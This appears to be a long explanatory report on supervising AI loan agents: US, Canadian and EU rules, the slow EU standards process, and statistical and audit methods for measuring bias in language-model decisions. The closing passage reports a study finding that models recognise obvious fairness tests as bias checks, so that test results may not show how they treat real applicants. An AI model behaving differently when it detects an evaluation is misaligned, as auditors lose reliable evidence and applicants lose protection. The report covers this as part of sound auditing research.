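The OCC's framework is for national banks and federal savings associations, so banks with state charters get their questions from other supervisors. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the state supervisors' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks by number, but most of the largest banks have national charters.

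The playbook matters most for small banks. Many state-chartered banks are far below the $30 billion threshold in the April guidance, which would have had limited relevance to them even if it had covered language models. They are also less likely to have specialists who can turn broad principles into a test plan. The playbook's questions and documents help them prepare before an examiner arrives. Examiners can choose whether to use it, as with the OCC's framework.

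Supervisors began asking about AI before either document appeared. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, spoke to six people who described growing efforts by October to contain the risks. The national bank in the example could have faced questions about its agent months before the OCC published its outline of them.

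### Have the agencies left banks to guess?

Critics think the agencies have left too much open. The American Banker essay accepts that they were right to withdraw a framework that did not fit language models, but argues that they should have replaced it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results. In the essay's view, the April guidance lets banks choose their own answers, but a bank with no answer would still be in trouble with its examiners.

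The essay is most convincing on responsibility. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. But agents may work in chains, with each one's output becoming the next one's input. Suppose one agent reads a loan applicant's tax return, another assesses whether the applicant can afford the loan, and a third writes the letter. If the first misreads the applicant's income, the other two could do exactly what their owners intended and the bank would still wrongly refuse the loan. The bank would need an owner for the whole chain, which the April guidance does not call for.

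The essay also argues, less convincingly, that the 2011 guidance carried full supervisory force whatever its label, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. But the Act concerns which documents agencies must submit to Congress, and a document can be a rule in that sense without binding banks.

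Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while some state attorneys general want Congress to cover it with more than guidance.

Others believe that supervisors already have much of what they need. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners have existing tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The OCC's refusal to treat AI as a separate risk fits this view. The loan agent creates credit risk if it approves people who cannot repay, compliance risk if it refuses people unlawfully, and operational risk if it loses their tax returns. Banks have staff and procedures for all three risks.

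This is a good argument about who should be in charge, but it does not settle how to test the agent. The credit risk team usually compares predicted and actual defaults, which would not reveal that a letter gave the wrong reason for a refusal.

Relying on examinations also requires examiners with enough time and authority. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*, reported that OCC head Jonathan Gould was limiting how many days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee. Federal regulators have also made it harder to issue and escalate criticism of a bank. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants them to reverse that change because of rising risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. These limits apply to supervision in general, but they weaken the case for leaving the details of AI to examiners.

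Another defence of the agencies is that detailed rules would soon be wrong. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) takes the regulators to be signalling that AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, though he insists that banks must still address the risks. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, welcomed the April guidance because it left room for responsible innovation. Banks benefit from fewer rules, so their approval is weak evidence, but the concern about timing is reasonable. A test designed for chatbots that only answer questions would not have covered the credit reports that an agent orders or the letters it sends.

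The concern applies much less to basic duties, such as naming an owner, having an independent check before use and keeping a record of changes. These would make sense for almost any system, including future ones. The 2011 guidance lasted fifteen years largely because it set general duties like these. The agencies could have kept those duties for language models and left the choice of tests open.

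The OCC's November framework addresses some of the criticism, since national banks now know which subjects an examiner may raise, but they still have to guess which answers are good enough. If the loan agent misreads 2 per cent of tax returns, the bank has to set its own threshold based on the possible consequences, without knowing whether the examiner will agree. It cannot easily learn from other banks, because examination findings are confidential. The promised request for information could help, as agencies normally publish the responses.

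### Canada's wider definition

By contrast, Canada's federal bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, expressly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. It published the final version of its model risk guideline, E-23, which contains this definition, in September 2025. The definition refers to results in general rather than quantitative estimates, so it can cover an agent that turns a loan application into a written recommendation. A Canadian bank should therefore enter such an agent in its model inventory, rate its risk, arrange an independent review and monitor it in use.

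The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, almost twenty months after publication, and the models that banks use will have changed considerably by then. Its principles are general enough that this may not matter much, but they are also too general to specify how many tax returns to test or how many errors to accept. A Canadian bank has a clearer duty than an American bank to validate its loan agent, but it will have to design most of the tests itself.

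## Why do standards arrive after the systems are in use?

Companies and the public started using AI without waiting for standards. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 53 per cent of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September. A European bank could deploy an AI loan agent today, yet by October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards requested by the European Commission was in force.

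People usually blame the delay on slow committees, a lack of good measurements, political choices, uneven participation, or technology that keeps changing. The European case is a good test of these explanations because many of its dates are public and the delay was serious enough that legislators changed the law.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard goes through five stages: request, drafting, public enquiry, vote and citation. The European Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the European Ombudsman to the Commission's president. The AI Act was still a proposal then, as the Commission noted when it amended the request in 2025, so experts began writing detailed requirements for a law whose text could still change.

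Experts in JTC 21 draft the standards, and European Commission staff attend as observers to explain the law but do not draft or vote. The Commission told the Ombudsman that about a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025, two months before the first deadline. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. JTC 21 missed the April deadline. In June the Commission extended it to August, which left barely enough time for a public enquiry, and JTC 21 missed that deadline too.

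During the enquiry, anyone with an interest can comment on a draft through a national standards body, and the experts revise the text before the vote.

So far only EN 18286, on quality management, has completed all five stages. The table combines enquiry dates from the software vendor Lumenova AI (2025), the voting date from CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, and the last two dates from Digital Policy Alert.

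| Step for EN 18286 | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission sends its request | 22 May 2023 | – |
| Public enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 29 months |
| Public enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Approval vote closes | 11 June 2026 | 20 weeks |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | 4 weeks |
| Citation takes effect | 14 October 2026 | 13 weeks |

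The process took almost 41 months, 29 of them before the public enquiry opened. The formal steps people tend to complain about, such as voting and citation, account for much less of the delay.

### The fast track of October 2025

After the second missed deadline, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025 to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a further formal vote.

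The small group is meant to speed up drafting, which takes most of the time. Skipping the vote saves less time, since EN 18286 spent under six months between the end of its enquiry and its adoption, and the experts needed part of that to revise the text. Skipping the vote also means that comments from the enquiry wait for the next version of the standard, so a company could have to follow a text with faults that people have already pointed out.

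The boards had also stopped registering new projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), they accepted that some of these proposals met a market need. The pause lasts until the requested standards have completed their public enquiries, and in practice until the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. Anyone who wanted JTC 21 to start a separate standard on agents would therefore have to wait until then.

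The European Parliament's researchers report that, despite the fast track, the other standards were still in development three weeks into the target quarter.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the deadlines

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to systems such as the loan agent from 2 August 2026, whether or not the standards were ready. In June the EU's two lawmaking bodies agreed to postpone the rules. The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The resulting law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

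The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law's official text, sets two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness.
- **2 August 2028** for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device.

Its preamble gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement. Another is that member states were late in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act, so finishing the standards on time would not have removed every obstacle.

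The European Commission (2025) proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. This would have spared companies from complying before they knew how, but it would also have made the law's start date depend partly on a private committee's progress. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these dates, but the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready.

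The postponement also means that more systems may never have to meet the rules. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without new obligations, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A software firm that launches a loan agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to other banks in 2028. If the firm then replaces the underlying language model, someone will have to decide whether that is a significant design change, and the firm has an interest in concluding that it isn't.

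Some of the changes could help the bank. Under strict conditions, the regulation lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed only providers to do this. The regulation does not require deployers to look for bias, and before using sensitive data the bank must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

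The regulation also gives the standards bodies more work, because the Commission must now ask them, without undue delay, for further documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the reform is mostly cosmetic and has only given the EU more time. Her main objection is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. But someone who wanted stricter rules could also argue that the reform only adds time, since a later deadline does not by itself produce a way to test a loan agent.

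### A code of practice for general-purpose models

By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested a standard for the language model inside the agent. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which was not in the original 2021 proposal, has applied since August 2025. Instead of a standard, the Commission refers providers to a code of practice. According to the European Parliament's researchers, the Commission presents this code as comparable to harmonised standards.

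Codes have a weaker legal effect than standards. A provider can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show how it meets its duties, but the Omnibus confirms that codes give no presumption of conformity. Because their effect is limited, it also drops the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal implementing act.

A code can appear sooner than a standard because it doesn't need a vote by national standards bodies, but it can leave a lot of detail for later. The eighth commitment of the EU's GPAI Code of Practice, for example, requires providers of the most capable models to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, after providers already had the code, the European Commission published a separate study on how to interpret this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation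 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which includes a legal analysis and a detailed checklist.

The code is of little use to the bank. From it, the bank may learn whether the company behind the model has someone in charge of large-scale risks, but not how often the loan agent misreads a tax return.

### What held up the drafts?

The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the effort of reaching consensus, and the lack of established practice in some areas the Commission wants to standardise. It describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Long delays also occur outside AI; the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade.

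CEN and CENELEC defend consensus in The European Files, arguing that collaboration makes standards clearer and builds trust, and that their agreements with ISO and IEC avoid duplicated work. A standard is also of little use if the companies and authorities that need it reject it. But consensus doesn't explain why some drafts take longer than others. A single working group in JTC 21 handles quality management, risk management and conformity assessment under the same convenor and rules, yet by October 2026 only its quality management standard was in force. The group may have worked on that one first. The subject probably mattered too, since quality management is largely about how a company organises its work, and committees have long experience of writing standards for that.

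Even there, the experts could not adopt an existing text. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in 2023, would satisfy the Act's article on quality management. It concluded that the two differed fundamentally in their purpose and their definitions of "risk". In ISO's management standards, risk concerns uncertainty that affects an organisation's objectives, while in the Act it concerns harm to people. A bank could manage the risk to its own objectives well by insuring itself against lawsuits from refused applicants, but this would not help the applicants.

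The lack of measurement methods probably explains more of the delay in the other drafts. The Commission checks, among other things, that a standard's tests are reproducible and can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. If researchers have not developed such a test for bias in a system like the loan agent, a committee can't create one by agreeing on a text. The committee can write a general requirement to test for bias, but the Commission may object that it isn't detailed enough, which was one of its complaints in February 2025.

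Some of the missing details are also choices about values. Gornet and Maxwell point out that nobody had used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act. The committee might have to decide, for example, how far the agent's approval rates may differ between two ethnic groups. Engineers could easily check whether the agent stays within a limit of five percentage points, but they have no special authority to say that a gap of five points is fair and a gap of six is not.

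The Commission's criteria make this harder because a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but should also avoid interpreting the law. If the committee sets a limit of five points, it is arguably interpreting discrimination law, but without a limit each provider has to choose its own. It would be more legitimate for the committee to ask for a transparent method and leave the limit to lawmakers or courts, but the bank would still not know what result it needs.

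Changes in the technology are a weaker explanation for the delay. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools, appeared eighteen months after the Commission's request, so the experts could hardly have planned for it. But there is little sign that they stopped to rewrite their drafts for agents, and subjects such as logging and risk management were already difficult. Changes in the law are easier to document. The Act took its final form in 2024, the Commission amended its request in 2025, and the Omnibus followed in 2026. Changes in the technology matter more for how useful the standards will be when they arrive, because late standards written for older systems may need revision almost immediately.

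### Who takes part, and who can watch?

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

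The Commission disputed the first point with a March 2025 survey of JTC 21, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is only modest evidence of balance, because a head count does not show who writes the text or attends every meeting, and an "independent" may have clients in industry. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so outsiders can't easily check.

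The EU also pays for some groups to take part. Its average annual grants, which cover all their standards work and not only AI, are about €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation. Small businesses have their own funded association, which leads the working group on quality and risk management. The Commission acknowledges that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

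Delay makes participation more uneven. A large company can pay someone to attend meetings for four years, while a charity may have to give up after one. When the boards choose a small drafting group from the experts who are still active, they favour those who could afford to stay. Uneven participation doesn't seem to have caused much of the delay, since a committee with fewer participants would normally finish sooner.

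The dispute over openness depends on when a standard becomes law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because their legal effects make them part of EU law. The Commission accepts that this applies to standards it has cited. Before a standard is cited, it argues, drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the campaigners that anyone who wanted to see the documents could ask to join through their national standards body.

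This legal line is clear, but it doesn't cover the period when the experts make the choices. By the time anyone could read a final limit on differences in approval rates, the committee would have settled it. The public enquiry is supposed to solve this problem, but the fast track weakens the enquiry by letting comments wait for the next version.

The Commission also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. Those rules would exclude people who work for AI providers, and the committee needs their technical knowledge. That is a good reason to let them take part, but not to keep the public from knowing whom they work for.

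In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. The Commission's refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001 supports her finding that it reviews the substance of standards.

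She was less satisfied with the secrecy. She stressed that transparency matters for any measure that plays a key role in carrying out EU law, and suggested how the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She can't compel the Commission to follow her suggestions, and the Commission can't easily change the internal rules of private organisations.

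### Should the rules have waited?

If the high-risk rules had applied in August 2026, a bank that built its own loan agent would have had to prove compliance without any harmonised standard in force. It would have chosen its own tests without knowing whether the authorities would accept them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that national authorities keep their powers over certain AI systems in areas that include financial institutions, so banks in different countries might have received different answers.

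Until 2025 no harmonised standard covered certain cybersecurity duties for radio equipment, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith. The loan agent's provider would have avoided that expense, because of the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor. The bank would instead have faced uncertainty, which can also be expensive if it has to rebuild the agent later.

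The case against waiting is that the carpenter may apply for his loan in 2026, and the postponement leaves him without the Act's high-risk protections for sixteen more months, though discrimination and data protection law still apply. The postponement also delays the high-risk requirements as a group, including some that need no new science. A bank can log which documents its agent read and what it recommended without a settled way to measure bias. Lawmakers could have introduced such duties first and postponed only those that depend on missing tests. Companies would have had to do two rounds of compliance work, but the authorities would have had records to examine when something went wrong.

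The extra time may also be too short. If a draft opened for public enquiry in early December 2026 and moved at the pace of EN 18286, it would reach the Official Journal in the second half of November 2027, about two weeks before the high-risk rules apply. Skipping the vote could save a few months, but providers would still need time to build the requirements into their products.

The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, has recommended using them for concerns about safety and fundamental rights that the standards do not address. This would at least move the choice of a fairness limit from a private committee to a public institution. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would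 reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Officials writing a specification for bias would also need a reliable way to measure bias.

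## How can bias be measured in a system that writes text and takes actions?

Good measures of bias exist for systems that make yes-or-no decisions. The bank can apply them to its credit score and to the loan agent's recommendations to approve or decline. They are much less useful for the agent's letters, its requests for documents and the other steps between application and decision. Even for simple decisions, the measures can conflict, so the bank has to choose which one matters before it can call a result fair.

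### Measures for yes-or-no decisions

The simplest measure compares selection rates, the share of each group that gets the favourable answer. If the bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, the ratio is 45 to 60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for employment, a ratio below 0.8 signals possible discrimination.

The ratio is easy to calculate but easy to misread. Approving 12 of 20 applicants against 9 of 20 gives 0.75 too, though a difference of three people could easily be chance. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, point out that the rule does not account for sampling error. The ratio also depends on whether the bank counts approvals or refusals. If it approves 99 per cent of one group and 95 per cent of another, the approval ratio is a comfortable 0.96, but applicants in the second group are five times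 as likely to be refused.

Selection rates also ignore whether the decisions were right. Error rates take this into account. Suppose the bank's score labels each applicant high-risk or low-risk, and the bank refuses everyone in the high-risk category. For each group, four quantities matter:

- **Base rate (p):** the share of applicants who would default.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** among those who would repay, the share whom the score wrongly labels high-risk.
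- **False negative rate (FNR):** among those who would default, the share whom the score wrongly labels low-risk.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** among those with a high-risk label, the share who would in fact default.

"Positive" here means a prediction of default, so a false positive is a good borrower whom the bank turns away.

### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that when groups have different base rates, a risk score generally cannot meet two requirements at once, though both seem reasonable. The first is that a high-risk label should be equally likely to be correct in every group (equal positive predictive value). The second is that false positive and false negative rates should be the same in every group.

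The proof is short. In a group of N applicants, Np would default, and the score catches Np × (1 − FNR) of them. For each defaulter it catches, it also wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV good borrowers, which follows from the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N(1 − p) applicants who would repay gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

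If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score's high-risk labels are never wrong. The table shows two groups of 1,000 applicants, each with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 (p = 0.3) | 500 (p = 0.5) |
| Would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Defaulters labelled high-risk | 240 | 400 |
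| Good borrowers labelled high-risk | 60 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 60 of 700, or 8.6% | 100 of 500, or 20% |
| Approved | 700 | 500 |

A good borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group A, although the label is equally reliable for both. The score also fails the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of approvals is 500 to 700, or 0.71.

The bank could bring group B's false positive rate down to 8.6 per cent, but only if the group's PPV or FNR changed. If it kept the PPV at 0.8, the bank would miss about 66 per cent of group B's defaulters instead of 20 per cent. If it could keep the FNR at 0.2, a high-risk label would mean a 90 per cent chance of default in group B and 80 per cent in group A.

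Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. The false positive rate was 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica had reported as evidence of bias. Others had cited as evidence of fairness that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova concludes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so somebody has to decide which errors matter most.

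The bank can calculate selection rates from its own records, but it can only estimate its false positive rate, since it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### What approval rates leave out

Suppose the loan agent approves both the carpenter and another applicant with the same finances, but asks the carpenter for one document and the other applicant for four. It also writes warmly to one and curtly to the other. Comparing approvals would not show either of these differences.

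Each of these differences needs its own measure. The bank can count document requests or the days until a decision. To compare tone, it would need people or another model to rate the letters, and the raters may have biases too. More measures mean more false alarms. If the bank checks twenty measures at the usual 5 per cent significance level and there are no real differences, it should expect about one to look significant. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but make real differences harder to detect.

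Small differences can also build up over several steps. If 98 per cent of one group's applicants and 95 per cent of another's continue at each of eight steps, while the rest give up or are refused, the ratio at any single step is 0.97. After all eight, 85 per cent of the first group and 66 per cent of the second remain, a ratio of 0.78. A bank that tested only the individual steps against the four-fifths rule would miss that the whole process fails it.

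### From stereotype questions to realistic job applications

Early bias tests measured what language models said about groups. BBQ, a widely used set of questions, covers nine characteristics such as age, religion and disability. A typical question describes two people and asks which one did something, without giving enough information to tell. A model that picks the stereotypical person scores worse than one that answers that it can't tell. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two other early tests, check whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotypical sentences than to their opposites. These tests can reveal crude prejudice, but an agent could score perfectly on them and still ask applicants from some groups for more documents than others.

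Researchers therefore turned to a method that economists had used to test human employers. The economists sent out pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, so any consistent difference in the response had to come from the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) recounts the main results for human employers. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applications with typically white names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

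This method suits language models because a researcher can submit thousands of pairs in a day. In early studies of this kind, telling a model not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still worked under more realistic conditions. They gave models real résumés with different names and four instructions against bias. With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

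They then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's company description, three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when they were also told to be highly selective.

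Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted those phrases. They did reduce the gaps to below 2.5 points by finding patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender and shifting them to a neutral midpoint. A bank that rents a commercial model usually can't do this, because it has no access to the model's internals. The experiment is still a reason for the bank to test the loan agent with its real instructions, lending policies and documents.

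### Tests on loan applications

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the loan agent's main decision. The researchers took real US mortgage applications that lenders had denied and made a second version of each. The second version kept the applicant's income, debts and loan the same, but replaced the neighbourhood's relative income and share of minority residents with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area that had a similar relative income. They gave the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small open models.

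Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Meta's Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 per cent of the original applications and 34.0 per cent of the altered ones. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at almost the same rate. But among the New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods that it denied in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3 per cent of the originals and 7.7 per cent of the altered versions. Applicants can't do much with that reason, and a bank that compared only approval rates would have missed the difference.

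Instructions against bias had mixed effects here too. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The gap in the use of "other" also appeared more often under most of these instructions.

These results probably overstate the risk for a well-run bank. The models were small, and the applications lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompt also stated the minority share outright, which a bank could leave out. The applicant's address would be harder to remove and can carry much of the same information.

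Bias can also enter before the decision. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that answer loan officers' questions about bank statements. The researchers added a transfer from a named person and asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. Across seven models, the assistants flagged 15.7 per cent of transfers from people with English names and 74.0 per cent of those from people with other names. They flagged 92.4 per cent when the names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, and 52.9 per cent when the same names were written in the Latin alphabet.

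Not every flag was an error, because a name in another script may be weak evidence that a payment came from abroad, and the question asked only what "could be" foreign. But the statement contained no other evidence of where the money came from. If the loan agent asks for proof of every flagged payment, a carpenter whose customers have Arabic names will have more paperwork than one whose customers have English names. The researchers reduced the gap from 58 points to 33 by having the assistants rate their confidence and keep only their surest answers.

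### Does bias grow as agents do more?

Morla and colleagues tried to measure this directly in hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote profiles with no demographic content and made six versions of each, differing only in the name, to signal three racial groups and two genders. Four models then judged the profiles under conditions that called for increasing agency. In the simplest condition the model decided at once, while in others it reasoned first, simulated a debate between two reviewers, or could ask for more information.

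The differences were small and did not grow steadily with agency. Only four of 34 combinations of model, subject and condition showed a consistent effect of the names, all in hiring. In those four, white men's names had the lowest average scores, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. No lending result was significant, and the models did not ask for more information from one group than another. However, each condition was a single request to a model, and no tools ran. The test therefore shows how models respond to agent-like instructions, but it does not show how a working loan agent treats people over a week of letters and documents.

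The project's most useful result for a bank may be statistical. A bank that compares scores across six groups should compare their range with that of six repeat runs, not two, because the range of six random numbers is naturally wider than the range of two. The researchers compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores, one for each name, with the gap between two runs on the same file. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, but normally distributed noise alone would make it about 2.25 times as large, so the names explained almost none of the difference.

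Several models working together can behave differently from any of them alone. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three models discuss credit and income cases until the models agreed. The researchers measured bias in several ways, including the difference in accuracy between men and women. In one group, this difference was about 11 points for each model alone but more than 13 after discussion. In another, discussion reduced it. Across all groups, discussion usually lowered bias slightly, but in extreme cases it increased bias as much as tenfold. So if the bank divides its loan process among three agents, it needs to test the whole process as well as each agent.

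Bias may also build up through an agent's memory. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a long-term memory and ran them through 100 exchanges, some of which included prejudiced remarks by the user. Every 20 exchanges, they tested the agents' decisions on matters such as salaries and credit. Bias increased over time and spread to unrelated subjects. Because the researchers inserted the remarks on purpose, the experiment shows that an agent can absorb a user's prejudice, but not how often this happens in real use. A loan agent that remembers officers' comments about past applicants would be exposed to this risk.

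There is still little evidence on bias in working agents. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents played members of different groups and made single choices between two options. It leaves to future research the question of whether disparities accumulate across tasks.

### Why do studies disagree about the direction of bias?

Some studies find that language models disadvantage women and minorities, others find that they favour them, and some find neither. The results differ partly because models have changed. Gao and colleagues tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of job applications. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured candidates with white names by 2.12 points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 points.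 Results for gender followed a similar pattern. A study of a 2023 model may therefore be correct but of little use in judging a model that a bank would buy today.

But differences between models can't explain all the conflicting results, because the same model can give opposite results. Llama-3.1-8B showed both the 3.01-point advantage for Black names and the 20-point gap against Hispanic neighbourhoods in the mortgage test. When Morla and colleagues gave the same model loan applications that differed only in the name, they found no significant effect. The tasks and prompts differed in many ways, but the most likely reason is how they indicated race or ethnicity. A name only hints at someone's background, while the mortgage prompt listed the neighbourhood's minority share as a figure next to the applicant's income and debts, where the model could treat it as relevant to the loan.

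The result also depends on which output the researchers examine. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. Every model's average salary estimate was between 1 and 3 per cent higher for men. The job lists tilted only slightly towards management for men, while the recommendations described women more warmly. A reader could conclude from the salary estimates that the models favoured men, or from the recommendations that they favoured women.

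Even that result needs careful interpretation, because the researchers also varied the wording of the résumés. Men's résumés used words like "decisive" and women's used words like "empathetic", to reflect how people often describe candidates. When the researchers tested the two causes separately, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap where they had a detectable effect, and the adjectives accounted for the rest. The adjectives also largely accounted for the warmer recommendations.

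The way a bias test presents candidates to a model can affect the result as much as the candidates' demographics. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked the models to rate candidates, accept or reject them, or rank them. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance showed a significant effect of race or gender after correction for the number of tests. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference they measured.

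They also found that when asked the purpose of an obvious fairness test, models identified it as a check for bias or fairness 89 per cent of the time. The models also ranked candidates with otherwise identical files as equal every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. Such a test can't show what a model would do with real applicants, whose files are never identical. The researchers therefore mixed candidates of different quality, so that no single request looked like a test.

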